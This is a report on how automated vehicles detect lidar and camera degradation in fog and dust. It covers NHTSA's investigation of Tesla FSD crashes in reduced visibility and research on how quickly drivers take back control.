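Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, measured the number and intensity of lidar points on test panels on real roads. Both fell in light rain and fell further in weak fog, heavy rain and thick fog, in that order. A drop in either can therefore warn that the lidar's performance has degraded, but it doesn't identify the cause.

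Combining several statistics works better. Vargas Rivero and colleagues mounted a car lidar on a roof and pointed it at a car park for nine months. They analysed echoes from the air within 5 m of the sensor separately from echoes off the asphalt about 35 m away. For each area, the software calculated statistics such as the number of echoes, their average distance and spread, and the width of the returning pulse. It then labelled each scan as clear, rain, fog or snow by comparing it with the most similar training scans.

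The classifier identified 83.7% of fog scans at night and 92.5% by day using echoes from the air, and 94.8% and 98.4% using echoes from the road. The road echoes would probably be less useful on a car, because much less light would come back. The roof-mounted laser hit the asphalt at about 45°, but a lidar 1.5 m above the road hits a patch 35 m ahead at only 2.5°. The classifier also has no category for dust, so it would have to assign a dust storm to one of its four labels.

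### From lidar echoes to a range in metres

To choose a safe speed, a driving system needs to know how far its sensors can see. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, estimates this distance from the lidar echoes that other software deletes as noise. A neural network first labels each lidar point as fog or not fog. The method then plots the logarithm of intensity against distance for the fog points between 0.5 and 3 m from the sensor. The slope of the best-fit line is −2α, where α is the fog's extinction coefficient and the factor of 2 accounts for light travelling out and back. Dividing a constant by α gives the range in metres.

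In two recordings of thick fog, α was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which Lee converts to a range of 17 to 19 m. Lee uses the constant 3.912 and describes it as the value for a 5% threshold, but it is the value for 2%. The 5% definition of visibility gives about 14 m.

Lee then drove a test car towards a stationary car in thick fog on a closed track and noted the distance at which a standard lidar detector first found it, which ranged from 27 to 47 m. The range from the formula alone predicted these distances hardly better than always guessing the average. A combination of four measures, including α and the number of fog points, had an average error of 1.99 m, compared with about 4.7 m for guessing the average. The test covered 14 recordings from only six fog scenarios.

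If the fog on the approach runs was as thick as in the two recordings, only about one hundred-thousandth of the laser light would survive the round trip to a car 27 m away. The echoes near the sensor therefore probably make the fog seem denser than it is along the road.

The method should also be much less accurate in thinner fog. At an α of 0.21 per metre, the intensity of the fog points falls by 65% between 0.5 and 3 m. At a visibility of 100 m, it falls by only 14%, which noise can easily hide. Lee also compared the estimates with instrument measurements of α in a public fog dataset. The typical error was 0.02 per metre. At a true visibility of 100 m, an error of that size would give a reading as low as 60 m or as high as 300 m.

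The method measures only the first 3 m of air, so it cannot detect a wall of dust ahead. It might help a car choose its speed once inside the dust, provided the network recognises dust as well as it recognises fog, but Lee tested only fog.

A single range can be misleading when dust is thicker in one direction than another. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) instead estimates the density of snow separately for each cell of a map around the vehicle. It also defines "p-visibility" as the distance at which the lidar has at most a probability p of perceiving an object. If the lidar detects 90% of cars at 20 m and 50% at 35 m, its 0.5-visibility is 35 m. A planner could use this value directly, although it would differ between black and white cars.

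### Dirt on the lens

Software can tell dirt on a lens from dust in the air because dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. Dirt also hides near and far objects alike, whereas airborne dust hides distant objects first. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) divides lens dirt into opaque types, such as mud, dust and snow, and translucent types, such as water.

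*SoilingNet* (2019) describes three uses for this information. The car can start its cleaning system, place less confidence in its vision software's output, or choose an image restoration method suited to the type of dirt. Locating the dirt lets the car keep using the clean parts of the image, rather than crudely switching off all vision software whenever there is dirt.

Outlining every patch of dirt pixel by pixel takes a lot of computing. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the image into tiles and estimates what share of each tile each type of dirt covers. A tile might be 60% mud and 10% water, for example, and a system that recorded only the main type would miss the water. This is about ten times as fast as the equivalent pixel-by-pixel method.

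If a monitor misclassifies airborne dust as dirt on the lens, the car will wash a lens that may be clean. Washing won't improve visibility in that case, and the leftover water can help dust stick to the lens. But if a patch disappears after washing, that shows it was on the lens.

### Comparing the sensors

If radar tracks a vehicle 60 m ahead and the lidar has no points there, the lidar has probably lost range. Radar is a good reference in dust because dust barely weakens its signal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a method that uses radar this way to diagnose camera and lidar faults. The comparison can fail when wet mud covers the radar, and it isn't possible in a car that relies on cameras alone, such as a Tesla.

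Agreement between sensors is much weaker evidence that they are working than disagreement is that one has degraded, because dust can hide the same truck from both the camera and the lidar. The taxonomy paper warns that fusion software often assumes that sensors fail independently. On an empty road, a blind sensor can also agree with a working one, because neither detects an obstacle.

Sensors can also disagree because one has moved. If vibration turns a lidar by 1°, an object 60 m away appears about 1 m to the side. Misalignment shifts all objects consistently, while dust removes distant and dark objects first, so a monitor that records the pattern of disagreement could tell the two apart.

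### A monitor that learns only from healthy data

Recordings of sensors in dust are rare, so it would help if a monitor could learn from clear conditions alone. Mukherjee and colleagues, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, published such a method in October 2026. It decides when a robot should stop using lidar to work out its position and use radar instead. The method summarises each lidar scan in twelve numbers, called features:

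- Six describe how the points fill the space: the number of points, the number of 3 m cubes that contain any, and the mean, median and two measures of spread of the density in those cubes.
- Two describe the intensity of the echoes: the median and the spread.
- Two describe motion: how fast the robot is turning, and how far the centre of the point cloud has moved since the previous scan.
- One is the distance between the robot's position according to lidar and its position according to radar.
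- One is the age of the latest scan.

The software rescales each feature by its average and standard deviation in healthy data. It then processes the features in five steps:

1. It collects the features of the latest 100 scans, which makes 1,200 numbers.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, reconstructs these numbers. The researchers trained it only on healthy data, so it should reconstruct healthy sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly.
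3. The software calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed numbers.
4. It averages the latest 50 errors so that a single odd value does not trigger an alarm.
5. If this average exceeds the alarm threshold, the robot switches from lidar to radar. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the errors in the healthy training data, meaning that 99% of those errors were lower.

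The autoencoder produces a new error only when a new scan arrives, so it cannot detect that the lidar has stopped sending data. A separate rule switches to radar when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

The researchers tested the method on a ground robot on two tunnel routes, each with and without dense artificial smoke. They trained the autoencoder on the clear run of one route. The robot kept using lidar throughout both clear runs. In smoke on the training route, it switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data became stale. The position calculated from lidar alone eventually drifted so far that its typical error was 18 km, measured against the method's own output.

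The researchers had no independent record of the robot's true position. In smoke, they compared the method's output with the position from radar, and the two typically differed by 1.1 m. This agreement is little evidence of accuracy, because the method outputs the radar position after it switches. The researchers do not report when the smoke reached the robot, so readers cannot calculate the detection delay from the 78 seconds.

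They then removed groups of features to see which mattered. Without the six spatial features, the robot switched only after 125 seconds. Without the comparison between lidar and radar positions, it switched at almost the same time as before. Without the two motion features, it switched about 3.6 seconds earlier, but with so few runs, such a small difference may mean little.

### The Luleå settings at highway speed

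The robot's lidar supplied about five scans a second, so the 100-scan window spans about 20 seconds and the 50-error average spans about 10. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 600 m in 20 seconds and 300 m in 10.

The alarm can come sooner than that, depending on how sharply the error rises. Suppose the average healthy error is half the alarm threshold and the car drives from clear air straight into dust. Each dusty scan then adds a fixed amount to the error of every window that contains it. The table shows how long the averaged error takes to reach the threshold.

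| Error of a dusty scan compared with a healthy one | Scans before the alarm | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 33 | 6.6 s | 198 m |
| 100 times as large | 10 | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| 1,000 times as large | 3 | 0.6 s | 18 m |

Thick dust would probably set off the alarm within a couple of seconds, but dust that thickens gradually could take much longer. If the lidar stops altogether, the car travels 45 m before the 1.5-second rule triggers the alarm. A car lidar with ten scans a second would halve the times in the table. A shorter window would also speed up the alarm, but random variation would cause more false alarms.

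The threshold produces some false alarms. By definition, 1% of the errors on healthy training data exceed it, which at five scans a second means one high error every 20 seconds on average. Averaging 50 errors removes isolated peaks. But each window shares 99 of its 100 scans with the next, so high errors tend to come in groups, which averaging doesn't remove.

A highway also varies more than a tunnel. If the training data include only city streets, an open desert road may look like a fault. If they include everything from bridges to empty plains, the errors on healthy data may vary so much that the threshold has to be high, which delays the alarm. Switching to radar would solve only part of the problem on a highway, because a car that can locate itself may still be unable to tell whether a stopped truck blocks its lane.

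### Warnings from the roadside

Sensors outside the car can detect dust that is still beyond the car's view. AASHTO Journal describes a $6.5 million warning system that Arizona's transportation department built along 16 km of Interstate 10 south of Phoenix. Thirteen roadside sensors use beams of light to measure the density of dust in the air, and a weather radar at Eloy can detect storms more than 64 km away. Staff in Phoenix can watch the road through cameras, and sensors in the pavement measure the speed and flow of traffic.

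When dust approaches, the control centre can lower the speed limit on electronic signs from 121 to as little as 56 km/h, and message boards warn drivers. An automated car would have to read these signs with its camera or receive the same information by radio.

A haboob moving at 97 km/h takes about 40 minutes to cover 64 km, so the radar could give ample warning. Dust channels are harder to detect. If the thirteen sensors are evenly spaced, they are more than 1 km apart, and a narrow channel could cross the road between two of them. Apart from the first mile in each direction, the speed signs are about 3.2 km apart. A car travelling at 120 km/h takes more than a minute and a half to get from one sign to the next, and a channel could form in that time.

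### Missed detections, false alarms and delay

A missed detection occurs when sensing is degraded and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm even though the sensors are working well enough. Detection delay is the time between the start of the degradation and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold usually reduces missed detections and delay but causes more false alarms.

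Because degradation is rare, even a good monitor can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose sensing is degraded in 1 minute out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, this gives:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 100 | 95 |
| Healthy | 99,900 | 999 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95, or about 9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At the original rates, if sensors are degraded for only 1 minute in 100,000, which may be closer to the truth for dust, about 1 alarm in 1,000 is correct.

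The same monitor's alarms are far more reliable when dust is likely. If Arizona's system has issued a dust warning and the sensors are degraded for 1 minute in 20, about 83% of the alarms are correct. A car could therefore use a lower alarm threshold after a dust warning and a higher one on an ordinary day.

Requiring two monitors to agree also reduces false alarms. If their errors are independent and each has the rates above, both raise a false alarm in only 0.01% of healthy minutes. With 1 degraded minute in 1,000, about 90% of joint alarms are correct, but the share of degraded minutes detected falls from 95% to 90%. Two monitors that use the same lidar data would help much less, since the same odd scene could mislead both.

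Published results are much worse than these assumed rates. In the Audi study, the classifier that used echoes from the air labelled 15% of clear night scans as rain, fog or snow. If each such label triggered an alarm and 1 scan in 1,000 showed fog, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. A real system would wait for several scans to give the same label, which reduces false alarms but delays the alarm.

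| Study | Test | Measured accuracy | What is known about delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Moving car on a closed track in thick fog | Detection distance predicted to within 1.99 m on average | About 0.4 s for smoothing and processing |
| Vargas Rivero and colleagues | Car lidar on a roof in natural weather | 83.7–98.4% of fog scans recognised | Each scan classified separately, always in steady weather |
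| Ding and colleagues | Simulated driving in fog | Typical error in α of 11–21% | New estimate every 5 m |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Robot in smoke-filled tunnels | No switch in two clear runs, a switch in both smoke runs | Start of smoke not reported |

Lee's result is the most relevant to a car on the road. Processing takes 60 to 70 milliseconds per scan, but each estimate is the median of 11 scans, five of which come after the moment being estimated. The total delay is about 0.4 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 13 m. None of the four studies measured the time from the start of degradation to an alarm, and none tested a monitor in dust.

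### Why fog-chamber results may not carry over

Fog chambers let researchers repeat a test under controlled conditions, but the fog in them behaves very differently from a dust storm. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), nozzles filled a chamber with water droplets until visibility was 10 m. The fog then thinned over about ten minutes while the lidar measured fixed targets. When a car enters a dust cloud, visibility falls within seconds while the scene changes around it. A monitor that averages over 20 seconds could therefore be far too slow on the road, even though it would perform well in the chamber.

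Even results for fog may not carry over from a chamber to the open air. In an earlier study, a method similar to the one Vargas Rivero and colleagues used outdoors recognised 99.8% of fog scans in a climate chamber. In the chamber, returning pulses became wider as the fog thickened. Outdoors at night, pulses from the road were narrower in fog than in any other weather. Vargas Rivero and colleagues think the angle at which the laser hit the road explains the difference. A monitor trained in the chamber to detect fog from wide pulses could have mistaken outdoor fog for clear air.

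Dust grains vary in size with the soil and can be smaller or larger than fog droplets. Dust can also settle on the sensors while filling the air. A monitor that learned how intensity relates to visibility in fog might still raise an alarm in dust but give the wrong visibility range.

Developers can add artificial faults to clear recordings. The Milan group released software with 94 routines that do this for cameras, lidar and radar. The software records when each fault begins and ends, which makes detection delay easy to measure. But the group did not calibrate the severity levels against real degraded sensors, and it says that monitors trained on artificial faults need validation on real data.

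### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would drive cars at highway speed into real blowing dust, probably on a closed road. Several instruments along the road would measure visibility, because a single one could miss a narrow channel of dust. Their clocks would have to match the car's so that researchers could tell when the degradation began. Black and white target vehicles at known positions would show whether the sensors had lost objects that matter. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (2026) describes an outdoor testbed with some of these elements. It runs radar, lidar and cameras alongside weather instruments in natural rain, fog and strong sun.

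The researchers would also need to inspect the sensor windows after each run to separate the effect of dirt on the windows from that of airborne dust. They should test the monitor on storms and soils absent from its training data. Splitting the scans of one storm between training and testing would inflate the results, because neighbouring scans are almost identical.

Such a test would have to be large. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 95% of dust encounters would require 59 independent encounters without a miss. Showing with the same confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours would require 300 hours of driving with healthy sensors and without a false alarm. Those hours should include low sun, empty desert and night driving, which could all resemble degraded sensing.

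## What did Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust show?

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an optional Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must always watch the road. It uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was running. These crashes show how Tesla's system for detecting reduced camera visibility performed on public roads, although published accounts report only one of them in dust.

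### The first four crashes

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four of Tesla's reports led the agency to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles. It lists glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of reduced visibility but does not match them to individual crashes. The table combines places and months from Notebookcheck with details from Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

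| Place and month | Reported conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rimrock, Arizona, November 2023 | Sun glare (see below) | A Model Y killed a pedestrian |
| Nipton, California, January 2024 | Dust storm | A Model 3 hit another car on a highway |
| Red Mills, Virginia, March 2024 | Cloudy | A Model 3 and another car collided |
| Collinsville, Ohio, May 2024 | Fog | A Model 3 hit a stationary object, causing a minor injury |

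The Nipton crash is the one that involved dust. Neither Tom's Guide nor NHTSA reports the visibility, the car's speed or whether the driver received an alert.

"Cloudy" is an odd entry for a crash in poor visibility. It probably comes from the federal report form. A copy published by Newsio (2022) has weather fields such as clear, cloudy, rain, and fog or smoke, but these don't record how far a driver could see.

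According to the Arizona police account reported by KQED, the fatal crash happened shortly after 5 p.m. on Interstate 17, where an earlier collision had closed the left lane. Two people had left their Toyota 4Runner to direct traffic around the collision. The Tesla hit the 4Runner and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. According to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*, sun glare had impaired drivers' vision in the earlier collision. As in the Pueblo pile-up, the first crash left an obstacle that later drivers had to notice in poor visibility.

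The Ohio crash is probably the one that Craig Doty, a Tesla owner, described to NBC News, which happened on 8 May 2024 in Camden, near Collinsville. The car's own video, described in The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in ‘full self-driving mode’ failed to detect*, shows the Tesla driving through heavy fog towards a crossing where a freight train was passing, without slowing down. Doty took control and swerved at the last moment, according to AutoTrader.ca's *Tesla on ‘Full-Self Driving’ Almost Hits Passing Train* (2024), and the car hit the crossing arm. NBC San Diego gives the car's speed as about 97 km/h, where the limit was 89 km/h.

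At 97 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 40 m before braking. If the train became visible only when it was less than 85 m away, even an attentive driver could not have stopped in time. The car would have had to alert the driver much earlier or slow down for the fog.

### From four crashes to nine

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, including the 2025 and 2026 models.

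By then, NHTSA had counted nine incidents, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency does not say how many crashes involved each failure. The two failures need different repairs, namely better detection if the monitor misses dust and earlier warnings if it recognises dust but waits too long.

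Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, again with no detection or too little warning. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not give the number of these crashes or make clear whether the nine include them.

If a car that FSD has been tracking vanishes from the middle of the lane, a monitor can use that as a clue that the cameras can no longer see far enough, but it gets no such clue when FSD never detects a stopped car.

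NHTSA also narrowed its definition of the suspected defect. The 2024 definition covered a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which could include driving too fast. The 2026 definition covered only a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Under the newer definition, a car that warned the driver in time but kept its speed in thick fog might not count as defective, even if it crashed.

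### Why Tesla uses cameras alone

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It developed a degradation detection system for this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

Tesla has not published how the system works. In a later letter, NHTSA asks about the training data and classification thresholds for a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that software trained on example images scores the camera view and triggers a response when the score crosses a threshold. Without radar, the car can only compare one camera with another, and a dust cloud ahead makes it harder for every forward-facing camera to see.

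Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the system worse because vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In messages to Electrek's editor, Musk conceded that adding high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek counters that such radars are now common.

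Musk's argument has some support, since bad data from one sensor can make a combined system less accurate. But a radar that adds noise on a clear day could still help in dust, when the cameras can't detect the car ahead. Radar might not have prevented these crashes, though. The Arizona Tesla hit a stopped vehicle, which an older radar might not have distinguished from a post beside the road.

### The update of 2024

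Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the Arizona crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time.

That is a weak claim, because an alert that came half a second earlier would have affected a crash without necessarily preventing it. Tesla's analysis also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the report that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA explains that its concern covers the system both before and after the update.

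### Does photon counting solve the problem?

Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting". By NHTSA's account of the call, Tesla said this eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The term suggests that the software uses the amount of light each pixel measures instead of a processed picture. This could help when a low sun is in view, because ordinary image processing may reduce a dark car to a few brightness levels. It could not recover detail from pixels that the sun has saturated.

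Photon counting might also help a little in dust. In the earlier example with 100 m visibility, the brightness of a black car 200 m away differed from the horizon's by about 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 100. That is less than one step in an image with 256 brightness levels, but about ten steps for a sensor with 4,096.

However, the number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons from the horizon on average, the count typically varies by 100, or 1%. This variation is about four times the difference in brightness between the car and the horizon, so the software would have to average many pixels to reveal the car. But a distant car covers few pixels, and thicker dust reduces the difference further.

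Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns only glare. The agency has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim and for its assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One divides a handover into time intervals, which Tesla must report for every condition in which FSD hands control to the driver and for each level of severity.

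| From | To |
|---|---|
| Fog, dust or another obscurity comes into view | FSD recognises reduced visibility |
| FSD recognises reduced visibility | FSD decides to stay on or disengage |
| FSD first detects reduced visibility | The driver receives an alert |
| The driver receives an alert | FSD disengages |

Suppose a wall of dust comes into the cameras' view 300 m ahead of a car travelling at 120 km/h. If the dust stands still, the car reaches it in 9 seconds. If FSD takes 5 seconds to recognise the dust and 1 more to alert the driver, the driver has 3 seconds before the car enters it. If recognition alone takes 9 seconds, the alert comes after the car is already in the dust.

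NHTSA also asked Tesla how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. The answer would give a number of seconds instead of "immediately before". Tesla must also describe any braking or steering when FSD disengages, and list the conditions that FSD cannot recognise.

NHTSA asked how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but not in dust. Although it also asked how many of the monitor's training examples show airborne dust, even complete answers might not reveal how far the cameras can see in it.

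In its letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla why in 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who is looking at the road can hear a chime but may not notice a silent message on the screen. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent or unnecessary alerts less annoying, but its reason is not public. The letter does not date the change more precisely, so it is unclear which version of the alert the cars in the 2024 crashes had.

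NHTSA also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility. If Tesla made FSD less likely to brake for a harmless patch of fog, it may also have made FSD slower to react to a real vehicle in fog. The agency asked for counts of correct and incorrect detections, which would show whether this happened.

NHTSA asked Tesla for emails, technical reports and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given it earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

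Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things that cameras miss. That may be right, but the title alone doesn't establish what Tesla tested or in what weather. NHTSA has the document, so its interest is better evidence than the title.

### What has Tesla answered?

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week before, it asked for more time on eight questions, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include questions about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the changes to false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about time intervals, the alert's colour and chime, and the monitor's error counts.

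As of 5 December 2026, no answer from Tesla appears to be public, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case. Tesla may have answered on time but confidentially, as it has repeatedly claimed confidentiality in this investigation. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that they reveal how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors. In August 2025, NHTSA filed a *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) because Tesla's request covered a whole response, leaving nothing to publish. Tesla also claimed confidentiality for data on 22 incidents in December 2025 and on eight in March 2026.

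Lawsuits have made little of this material public. The Washington Post sued for Tesla safety records, and in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that crash narratives and software versions may stay confidential, according to Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). But the judge was not convinced that releasing data on the operational design domain would cause harm. Tesla has also settled the lawsuit over the Arizona death on undisclosed terms, so the evidence will not come out at trial. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* also reports that Tesla said it had changed cameras on older vehicles and was working with regulators.

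### The driver's duty to supervise

Tesla maintains that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. Level 2 systems require this supervision. A driver can usually see fog or dust without an alert and slow down or take over. Doty accepted responsibility for the Ohio crash and said he might have become complacent.

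The argument is weaker when the driver can see better than the cameras. A sun visor may protect the driver's eyes while the low sun blinds a camera, and without an alert the driver cannot know that FSD can no longer detect the road ahead. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla's public statements may have added to the confusion. NHTSA's July letter lists 15 of them, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". However, Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision. The public documents don't show whether any driver in the nine crashes had read the posts or the footnote.

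The Cybercab, a Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If its cameras lose sight of the road, nobody in the car can take over the steering.

### How much can nine crashes prove?

The nine crashes do not show how often Tesla's monitor misses poor visibility. When an alert comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. The monitor could work well in most fog and still have failed in every crash that NHTSA reviewed.

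There is also no crash rate, because the distance driven in poor visibility is unknown. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million km over 10 million km of such driving, but only 0.009 over 1 billion km. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, but not for mileage in fog, glare or dust. Without that figure and a matching one for human drivers, nobody can tell whether FSD is more dangerous than a person in the same conditions.

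The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have caused under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is separately auditing Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crash (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). One of the nine is on the list of late reports that NHTSA (2025) published when it opened the audit. Tesla blames the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed.

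The engineering analysis will also examine six more recent crashes that may be related. NHTSA has not described the weather in those six crashes or in five of the original nine.

This makes the findings hard to apply to dust. Glare comes from a bright light in clear air, so a better camera may overcome much of it, but no camera can restore light lost in fog or dust. If the three incidents that Tesla's update may have affected all happened in glare, they provide almost no evidence about whether the update would help in a dust storm. NHTSA has not published which three they were.

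## How quickly and how well do people take back control?

Even when a car detects dust early and alerts the driver, the driver still has to stop reading, look up, work out what is wrong and start driving. Researchers have timed this process in more than a hundred studies, many of them in simulators with a clear view of the road. In one simulator experiment in fog, drivers responded within a few seconds on average, but many hit or nearly hit a stopped car.

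### From the request to steady driving

During a takeover, the driver notices the request, looks up, puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, makes sense of the scene, and steers or brakes. These steps overlap. The driver then needs a while longer to drive steadily again.

Making sense of the scene is called situation awareness. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, divide it into three levels, which are perceiving what is around the car, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen. A driver who looks up at a brown haze may see it at once without understanding that it is dust or anticipating that the truck ahead is about to disappear into it.

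Li, Blythe and colleagues timed several of these steps in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles* (2018). Their drivers were reading aloud from a tablet when they were asked to take over and avoid a stationary car. In clear weather, they took an average of 2.5 seconds to get their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. They first deliberately steered or used a pedal after about 3.8 seconds, and indicated to change lanes after 8.8 seconds.

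Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns more than 2° or a pedal moves more than 10% of its range. Some count an earlier moment. In *Highly automated driving*, for example, drivers could take control by pushing a button on the steering wheel.

Measured takeover time can more than double depending on how it is defined. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) asked drivers to press a button before taking over the driving. Drivers pressed it after an average of 3.1 seconds but took another 3.9 seconds to steer or use a pedal, for a total of 7.0 seconds.

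### How long takeovers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from earlier research, in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Means in the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so some drivers must have taken even longer.

Takeovers in road tests were faster. The review calculates a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably test drivers watching the road, so this figure is a poor guide to how fast a car owner absorbed in a film would react.

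Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers are fairly quick and a few are very slow. Suppose nine drivers take 2 seconds each and a tenth takes 9.2 seconds. The mean is 2.72 seconds, but a car that allowed only that long would leave the tenth driver about 6.5 seconds short.

The younger drivers in Li and colleagues' experiment took 4.24 seconds on average in fog, with a standard deviation of 2.52 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, about 39% would need longer than the mean, about 12% would need more than 7 seconds, and about 3% would need more than 10 seconds.

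Takeover time also depends on how much time the driver has. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, and they took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. Drivers can evidently hurry when they have to, so a short takeover time may reflect an urgent situation rather than an alert driver.

### Reading, video, sleepiness and age

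Tasks that occupy both the eyes and the mind seem to slow drivers' reactions most, although the evidence is weak. *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to compare reaction times after listening to music, watching videos, and reading news and summarising it aloud. On a highway, reaction times were shortest after music and longest after the news task, but on city streets they were longest after videos.

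Only 18 people took part, and after invalid data were removed, the reaction time comparisons included only 12 or 13. The difference between video and reading was very small. Recordings of three participants' eye movements suggest that summarising news also made them slower to look back at the road.

Traffic can delay a takeover more than a secondary task does. In another experiment from Liang and colleagues' review, younger drivers without a task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. But a phone call leaves the eyes free, so this doesn't show that reading would add as little delay.

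Sleepiness can make a takeover worse even when it doesn't delay the first response. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a study in which drivers had 5 seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing.

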